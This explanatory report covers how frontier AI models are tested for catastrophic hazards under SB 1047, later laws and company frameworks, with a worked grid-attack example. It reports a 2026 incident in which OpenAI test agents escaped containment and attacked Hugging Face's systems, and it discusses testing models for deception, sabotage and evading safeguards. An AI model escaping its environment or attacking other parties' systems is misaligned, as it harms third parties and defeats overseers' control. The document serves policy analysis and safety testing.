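# Testing frontier AI models for catastrophic hazards before release: reasonable assurance and repeatable tests

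## What "reasonable assurance" and repeatable tests mean in law

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models and test each one before release. Most of the tests measure how useful the model is, but hazard tests check whether it could cause or enable a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into the computers that run a power grid.

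In a simple hazard test for hacking skill, testers build a copy of a company network on isolated machines, give the model a command line and a target, and count how many attempts succeed. The harness is the software around the model: its instructions, tools, memory, budget and scoring. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays the same, so repeating the test requires the harness as well as the task.

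A safeguard is a measure that stops people from using a dangerous ability. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for misuse and limit access. Testers can run a hazard test with the safeguards off to learn what the model can do, or with them on to learn what an ordinary user could get from it.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for hazards. The governor vetoed it, but two requirements from its drafts remain relevant. Developers would have had to reach "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and to describe their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The wording of both requirements changed considerably between March and August.

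### The models and harms that SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, while the dollar thresholds rose only with inflation.

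The catastrophes in question had a name, "critical harm", and a definition in four parts:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or for which it gives precise instructions;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
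- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill gave no number for mass casualties. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Testers therefore have to compare the model with the other sources available to an ordinary person, which they cannot do by quizzing the model alone.

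### From excluding a possibility to giving assurance

The earliest drafts let developers use testing to avoid the bill's heavier duties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyzes the version of 20 March, a developer had to consider before training a covered model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, leaving a reasonable margin for safety and allowing for changes that people might make to the model after training.

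A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of the listed catastrophes in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. Researchers call that difference uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already have. The definition included abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore did little to help a developer qualify for the exemption, since an expert might undo that training.

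A developer that could make the determination had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, the developer had to put cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place before training. After training, it had to test the model to see whether it could then make the determination. According to the committee, a developer that made a good-faith error remained within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations.

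In April the drafters renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", as the marked-up text in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows, but kept the standard. A later draft, which the legislation-tracking site LegiPlex reproduces with its deletions, replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". A developer now had to provide reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The difference is hard to measure, but a developer that must exclude a possibility fails as long as the possibility remains open, whereas assurance comes in degrees.

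The bill lost this exemption in June. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed deleting it and putting every developer of a covered model under the same duties. FastDemocracy, another tracking site, records that the committee approved the amended bill by eight votes to none. The amended bill required the safety protocol to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model and its derivatives, such as modified copies, posed no unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm.

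The exemption required a developer to show that its model lacked a dangerous ability. The June text instead required it to show that the risk of harm was not unreasonable, a standard that a capable model with good safeguards might meet. Tests of the safeguards therefore became as relevant as tests of the model.

Lawmakers defined "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Developers had to judge what probability of a model causing or enabling a critical harm counted as an "unreasonable risk", and how confident they had to be that the probability was below that limit to have "reasonable assurance". The June text gave no figure for either. Two developers with identical test results could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they were allowed to release a model, because one wanted more confidence or tolerated less risk.

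### The charge that developers would have to prove safety

According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, opponents commonly complained that the standard would require developers to "prove", "guarantee" or "certify" that no possible use of their model would end in catastrophe. Caltech researchers who opposed the bill called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agreed that it is hard to bring out everything a large language model can do, and that the methods for doing so are still developing, but replied that the bill had never required such confidence. When the Caltech letter appeared, the text already said that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

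The reply shows that "prove" was the wrong word, because the law did not require certainty, but it does not answer a better complaint, that a developer could not tell in advance how much testing would be enough. A company that ran fifty tests and found nothing would not know whether fifty were sufficient, and no regulator or court had yet decided a case that could guide it. The critics also had a stronger case against the March wording than against the text they were attacking by the summer. Under the March wording, a developer had to "reasonably" exclude the possibility that a model "may come close" to a dangerous ability after modifications by experts the developer had never met, which does resemble proving a negative.

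The Assembly committee wrote that the requirements were "not onerous" and that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If that was right, the bill mostly turned voluntary promises into duties. But companies could follow those procedures faithfully and still learn too little to provide assurance.

### What auditors mean by the same words

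Accountants have used "reasonable assurance" for decades, and their meaning is more exact. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board defined it in ISAE 3000 (Revised), a 2013 standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. In each engagement, one party is responsible for the subject matter, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions, and someone measures it against stated criteria. An independent practitioner then gathers evidence on whether the result is materially wrong and reports a conclusion to the people who will rely on it.

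"Engagement risk" is the risk that the practitioner gives a clean conclusion about a statement that is materially misstated. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the emissions statement is, in all material respects, prepared according to the criteria. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention that suggests a material misstatement.

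The standard sets no percentage either, and "acceptably low" depends on the circumstances and on professional judgement. Auditors, however, work to criteria fixed in advance and are independent of the party whose statement they check. The June text of SB 1047 gave developers no such criteria and required them to give assurance about their own models, using tests they had selected themselves.

"Reasonable assurance" can therefore apply to very different claims about a model. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer ran every test in its protocol and reported every result, because the auditor can check this against logs and documents. An auditor can't do the same for the claim that a model cannot materially help a novice make a pathogen until experts agree on criteria for judging it, and a clean opinion on the first claim does not support the second. Many published hazard-test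 results also have the form of limited assurance, whatever the developer calls them. The testers report that they found no sign of the dangerous ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they looked.

### Reasonable care in the final bill

In August, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" in the bill, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. FastDemocracy records that the amended text went before the Assembly on 19 August.

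Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law, and it already applied in California. In the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee had cited the Civil Code's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. A court compares the defendant's conduct with what a sensible person in the same position would have done, so a careful defendant can escape liability even if harm occurred.

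In the final text the safety protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The testing procedure had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether the model, or a derivative of it, posed such a risk. The California Legislature listed four considerations for judging a developer's care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

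- the quality of the safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

Comparing developers shows most clearly what the change of wording did. Suppose every company tests for biological risk with the same multiple-choice quiz, which misses the practical skills that matter in a laboratory. Under reasonable assurance, a developer that relied on the quiz has not met its duty, because the quiz cannot support the confidence required. Under reasonable care, the developer can point out that its testing was as good as anyone's, which would help its defence but not settle the case. But once one developer adopts a better test, its competitors have to explain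 why they did not.

The final bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This prohibition depended on the risk itself rather than on the developer's care, so a developer might have tested carefully and still broken it if the risk was in fact unreasonable. Each year a senior officer also had to sign a statement of compliance that included an assessment of the risk that following the protocol might not be enough.

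For a violation that caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

### A repeatable procedure, with no promise of a repeated result

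The June text had placed the duty to make tests repeatable in the safety protocol, which a developer had to write before training. It required the protocol, without qualification, to provide "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Because the protocol was written before training, it could not include the test results.

The final bill moved the duty to the period before release and improved it by tying it to the tests that the developer had actually run. A developer first had to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It then had to record the specific tests and results used in that assessment, in enough detail for third parties "to replicate the testing procedure", and keep the record for as long as the model remained available, plus five years. However, it had to record this information only "as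 and when reasonably possible".

The qualifier has legitimate uses, because some hazard tests contain information that would help someone make a weapon, and others rely on expert judgement that no document fully captures. But the bill did not limit the exception to those cases. A developer in a hurry to release could argue that keeping full records had not been reasonably possible in the time available, and the bill contained no criteria for deciding whether that excuse was valid.

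The bill required that a third party be able to repeat the testing procedure, but not that they get the same result. This distinction matters for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random. A second team could follow the developer's record exactly and see the model succeed at the same hacking task four times in ten, where the developer had seen two in ten. The record would still comply. The bill left scientists to determine whether such a difference was due to chance or a problem with the first test.

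The bill's "replicate" also matches the weaker of two ideas in research usage, a rerun, which repeats the same test on the same model with the same materials. A fuller replication investigates the same question with a new test, using new materials, a new harness or new participants. A rerun can expose a scoring mistake or an undisclosed choice of settings, but if the test was a bad measure of danger, a rerun will repeat the error. The record that SB 1047 required would have made only a rerun possible.

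It was unclear who would rerun the tests. From 2026 a developer had to hire an outside auditor every year to assess compliance with the bill's requirements and the developer's internal controls, and had to give the auditor unredacted materials as necessary. The Attorney General could request the unredacted protocol and audit report, and the public would get redacted copies of both. The developer had to record the tests but did not have to publish the record. The section that required the record also gave outside researchers no right of access to the model, so a third party could have had a complete description of a test but no model to run it on.

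### The veto and the laws that followed

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not object to the aim of preventing catastrophe.

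Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. SB 53 became law in September 2025. A note from the law firm Jenner & Block, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, describes it as the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier models.

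SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The threshold of harm differs from SB 1047's and covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did. The law sets no standard of assurance that the model itself must meet, and it has no counterpart to SB 1047's clause on replicating the testing procedure.

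New York's legislature included that clause in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The act required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and it also used SB 1047's qualifier "as and when reasonably possible". The March 2026 amendment rebuilt the act largely on the model of SB 53, with a published framework at its centre, and appears to have removed the replication requirement.

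The European Union's AI Act goes further on the quality of tests. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also document their adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories commit to making their evaluations reproducible and, with exceptions, to bringing in independent external evaluators.

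The table compares these texts with SB 1047 as of December 2026. It does not cover Illinois's SB 315, the proposed federal FRONTIER Act or Executive Order 14409.

| Text | Status | Who must act | Testing | Record | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Reasonable care to evaluate the risk of critical harm | Enough detail to replicate the procedure, as and when reasonably possible | Yearly audit of compliance |
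| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million | As the developer's own published framework provides | Published summaries of assessments and results | Developer discloses the role of outside evaluators; none required |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | Replaced by the 2026 amendment | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Under a written safety protocol | Enough detail to replicate the procedure, as and when reasonably possible | State officials may see the protocol |
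| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers, on lines similar to SB 53 | As the developer's published framework provides | Published framework and reports; replication duty apparently dropped | Oversight by a state office |
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Technical documentation of evaluations and results | The Commission may request information and evaluate the model itself |
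| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories | Rigorous evaluations for each systemic risk | Model report to the EU's AI Office; evaluations to be reproducible | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions |

The strongest provision for repeatable testing is thus in a European code that companies may decline to sign. The American texts have largely replaced such testing with a duty to describe a risk process publicly. Publication lets outsiders hold a company to what it has announced. But readers can't rerun a test from a summary of its results, and a company can easily follow a framework that commits it to little.

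On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also provides for outside checks. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company follows its own procedures. Whether those procedures would catch a dangerous model is a separate question, and it is also what distinguished the developer's assurance from the auditor's.

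### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over harm allegedly caused by its testing. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the decision to test models known to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

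The suit rests on two old and general bodies of law, both cited in the complaint's caption. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let agents enter other parties' systems without authorisation. The state also claims, under nuisance law, that unsafe testing endangered a considerable number of people and that the potential harm outweighed the social value of testing that way.

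Neither claim requires the state to show that OpenAI lacked reasonable assurance about a model it meant to release. The deception claim depends on what the company told the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI had said that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. If a court finds this was untrue, the state does not have to establish how much testing a frontier model requires.

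SB 1047 would have covered such an episode only in part. The duty to assess a model and record the tests, and the prohibition on unreasonable risk, would not have applied until a developer wanted to use the model for something other than training or reasonable evaluation. Other duties would have applied from before training. Developers would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down, and would have had to take reasonable care over further measures against critical harm. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would have been debatable whether an attack on one company's servers met that condition.

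According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The office says its subpoenas have produced little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the accompanying allegation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

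OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models did, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that the company's steps included technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

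The state wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation. That amount is far smaller than the percentage-based penalties in SB 1047, but there could be many violations, and an injunction might cost the company far more. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

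## Turning "no critical harm" into claims that a test can contradict

No test can show that a model will cause no critical harm, because that claim covers every user, target and method, including methods nobody has thought of, for as long as the model is in use. If testers try a thousand attacks and all of them fail, they have learned only about those thousand attacks.

Testers replace the broad claim of "no critical harm" with narrower claims that a test could contradict, such as "this model does not help people without laboratory training to grow this harmless stand-in for a pathogen". If people with the model succeed far more often than people without it, that claim is false. How much testers can learn about the broad claim from the narrow ones depends on how well the narrow ones cover the ways a catastrophe could happen.

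### The route to harm

A threat model describes who might cause a harm and how. It can lead to a test only if it names the actor, the route to the harm and the steps along it, the step where the AI model would matter most, and the result that would show the model matters there. Companies usually develop threat models with subject experts, who draw on historical data and forecasts of what AI models will be able to do, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

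OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on catastrophic risks, divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose a biology graduate with little laboratory experience tries to make one. Ideas are easy to find, but experiments fail for reasons that textbooks don't mention, and the graduate has nobody to ask. If experts agree that most such attempts would fail for this reason, laboratory troubleshooting is the bottleneck, and testers can measure whether the model removes it.

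The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. It supports a claim of safety only if the experts chose the right step and the actor has no way around it. A threat simulation avoids these assumptions by having people attempt a long stretch of the route, some with the model and some without. Developers can also compare a new model with an older one that they judged safe. This takes less work, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over.

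### Cannot, will not, or safeguards prevent it

A developer can argue that a model cannot do the harmful thing, that it can but will not, or that it can but safeguards prevent it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls these inability, alignment and control arguments. The three arguments require different evidence, and a test of one may have no bearing on another.

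To test the claim that a model cannot do a dangerous task, testers remove its safeguards and try to get the best performance they can from it. A single genuine success at the task contradicts the claim. Failures support it only weakly, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a frontier model's ability as a lower bound.

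"Will not" is a claim about the model's own conduct. Testers have to watch the model in many situations where it has the means and opportunity to cause harm, and look for deception, sabotage or disregard of instructions. This evidence does little to rule out harm by malicious users, because a model with no tendency to attack a power grid may still help a user who disguises an attack as maintenance work. Training a model to refuse such requests counts here as a safeguard, because the user will try to defeat it.

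To test the claim that "safeguards prevent it", testers attack the whole system, including its filters and monitoring. OpenAI lists several such claims. One is that users cannot get past the model's refusals, which a single reliable workaround would contradict. Another is that monitors will catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Testing that claim requires a limit on the harm and a deadline for the monitors to act. OpenAI also allows for the claim that the people with access can be trusted, which depends more on checking those people than on testing the model.

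Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A model that refuses every question in a biology test scores zero, just as it would if it could not answer any of them. A developer that reports this score as inability has instead measured a safeguard, which may be fragile.

As their models improve, developers usually can no longer argue that the models are incapable of critical harm. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Three months later it released ChatGPT Agent, which rated "high" for biological risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a mixture of defences: isolated environments during research, alignment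 tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

### Compared with what?

A person who could build a weapon without the model gains little from its advice. Testers therefore need a baseline, meaning what someone can do without the model. Suppose 5 percent of novices complete a task with a textbook, 20 percent with a search engine and 25 percent with the model. The model adds 20 percentage points over the textbook but only 5 over the search engine. Both figures are correct, so a developer that chose the baseline after seeing the results could report whichever it preferred.

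SB 1047 made such a comparison necessary by excluding harm from information available from "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative". A developer could point to textbooks, websites or small AI models below the bill's thresholds, but not to a competitor's frontier model. Without that limit, the first company to release a dangerous model would have given all the others an excuse. The exclusion applied only to information, so it offered no defence to a developer whose model carried out an attack itself, even if many manuals described the attack.

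Some company policies fix the baseline in the past. OpenAI measures help to novices against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from accepting a series of small increases, each measured only against the previous model, that add up to a large one. But it makes experiments harder, because ordinary search engines in 2026 show AI answers, and testers who want a 2021 comparison group have to block them.

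Both companies also allow some comparisons with competitors. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve a risk report if such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to proceed. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

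### OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds

A capability threshold sets in advance the level of ability at which a developer must act. The OpenAI definitions below come from its April 2025 framework. OpenAI repeated the Critical definition for cybersecurity in August 2026, although by then it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Anthropic definitions come from the July 2026 version of its policy. CB-1 is shorthand for its threshold on non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for its threshold on novel ones.

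| Level | Who uses the model | Ability | Stated baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | A novice with "a basic relevant technical background" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables the novice to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards against misuse before release; stronger security |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or nobody | Enabling the expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or making a biological threat without human intervention | None | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
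| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Not specified | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | None beyond "existing bottlenecks" | As for High above, plus safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Nobody, or someone who sets a broad goal | Developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets | None | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
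| Anthropic CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None | Maintain or improve current filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require | Example given: the best AI models of 2023 | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection |

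A zero-day exploit is a way of using a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 concern almost the same kind of novice, but High requires the novice only to create a known threat, while CB-1 also requires them to deploy the weapon. A model that helped novices produce a weapon but not disperse it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's.

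Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the previous wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording suggests a clearer experiment, in which a team with the model but no leading specialist tries to match a team that has one. The new threshold may also be harder to cross, because a model can greatly speed up a team that already has a leading specialist without replacing that specialist.

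The companies' definitions also describe larger harms than SB 1047's. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, hundreds of times SB 1047's $500 million. Anthropic describes the weapons in CB-2 as capable of causing events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model could stay below every company threshold and still enable a harm that the bill covered.

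### Early warnings and the "cannot rule out" rule

A developer that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may get that proof too late, because training continues between tests and users keep finding better ways to use a finished model. Testers therefore set early-warning thresholds below the dangerous level. These thresholds will produce some false alarms, but staying below one is stronger evidence of safety than narrowly missing the dangerous level.

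OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for scores on automated tests. A model that reaches one has not necessarily reached High or Critical. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, can decide that the model has reached that level, or ask for deeper work such as testing by outside experts.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the dangerous level, measured in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged, on its page of changes to the policy, that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

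Results near a threshold are often inconclusive, so a developer needs a rule for handling them. If it acts only on proof that a model has reached the threshold, it benefits from poor tests, because they rarely prove anything. The precautionary rule treats a threshold as reached unless the developer can rule it out. Anthropic moved toward this rule in its 2024 revision by requiring an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

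OpenAI prepared to apply the rule to cybersecurity in December 2025. Axios reported that the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. Scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to the model's system card, OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for a launch.

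The rule was more demanding when OpenAI applied it to the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls, while continuing to evaluate the model. This initial response was narrower than the framework's instruction to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI might reply that the new controls were those safeguards, but in that case it was setting the standard while judging the model.

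On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met it. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The precaution proved justified in this case because it brought in controls more than three weeks before OpenAI was ready to make a finding.

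This rule works poorly when a threshold is vague, because a developer can hardly ever rule it out and every new model ends up with the same label whether it is dangerous or not. Anthropic tried a compromise on one of its thresholds for automated AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

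### Worked example: an attack on a power grid

Suppose a developer wants to test a model against the part of SB 1047's definition of critical harm that covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, using its damage figure of $500 million. The California Legislature defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. A regional power grid would qualify. The figures that follow are invented.

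The developer first converts the dollar damage into something testers can observe. Analysts estimate that a blackout would cost $25 million an hour, so an attack would have to keep the power off for 20 hours to reach $500 million.

The actor is a criminal group with ordinary hacking skills and no experience with the equipment that runs a power grid. The group has to enter the utility's office network, cross into the network that controls the equipment, learn to operate it, cut the power and stop the staff from restoring it. Experts judge that most such groups would fail to cross between the networks or to learn the equipment, so the model's help would matter most at those two steps.

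Because the law covers both conducting an attack and giving instructions for one, the developer needs two tests on a replica of the grid, both with safeguards off. In one, the model attacks alone. In the other, teams of people attack with the model's help, while comparison teams have the internet, standard hacking tools and AI models too small for the law to cover.

The pass mark depends on how much extra risk the developer considers reasonable. Suppose the comparison teams black out the replica for 20 hours in 2 percent of attempts, and analysts expect one real attempt a year. If success on the replica carries over to real grids, which is a large assumption, the expected damage without the model is 2 percent of $500 million, or $10 million a year. If the model raised success to 10 percent, the expected damage would be $50 million a year. SB 1047 did not specify whether an extra $40 million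 a year was unreasonable, so the developer has to decide and give its reasons before the test. Suppose it treats an increase of $40 million or more as unreasonable and applies the same 10 percent limit to the model working alone. The testable claim is then that the assisted teams and the unaided model will each succeed in fewer than 10 percent of attempts. The developer also sets an early-warning threshold, which the model crosses if it reaches the control network in any run.

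If the assisted teams succeed in 12 percent of attempts, the developer can no longer argue that the model cannot help. The developer can still argue that safeguards prevent the harm, but that requires a new test with the safeguards on and attackers trying to get around them. If the model passes, the developer has evidence about this kind of group and grid. A more skilled group, or an attack on a water system, would need a separate test.

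### How the claims go wrong

The most serious mistake is to leave out a route to harm, because no test result can then reveal the omission. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The study assessed written policies, which may differ from what the companies do, and some have changed since. Policies can also omit known risks. SB 1047's definition of critical harm included nuclear weapons, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of its main categories in 2025, partly because it could not study them fully outside a classified setting. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A reader can find such gaps by comparing a company's list with the legal definition, but others appear only after an incident. A threat model limited to misuse by customers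 would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing.

Another common mistake is to use a proxy task that differs from the real one in a way that matters. The Frontier Model Forum lists the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy among the benchmarks in common use. It tests knowledge that might interest malicious actors, but someone can answer its questions well and still be unable to keep a cell culture alive. Capture-the-flag exercises have a similar problem because their designers put in a flaw for the player to find, whereas a well-defended company has tried to remove its flaws. Testers can check a proxy by giving it to people whose real skill they know. If experienced laboratory workers score no better than students who have only read about the work, the test is not measuring practical laboratory skill.

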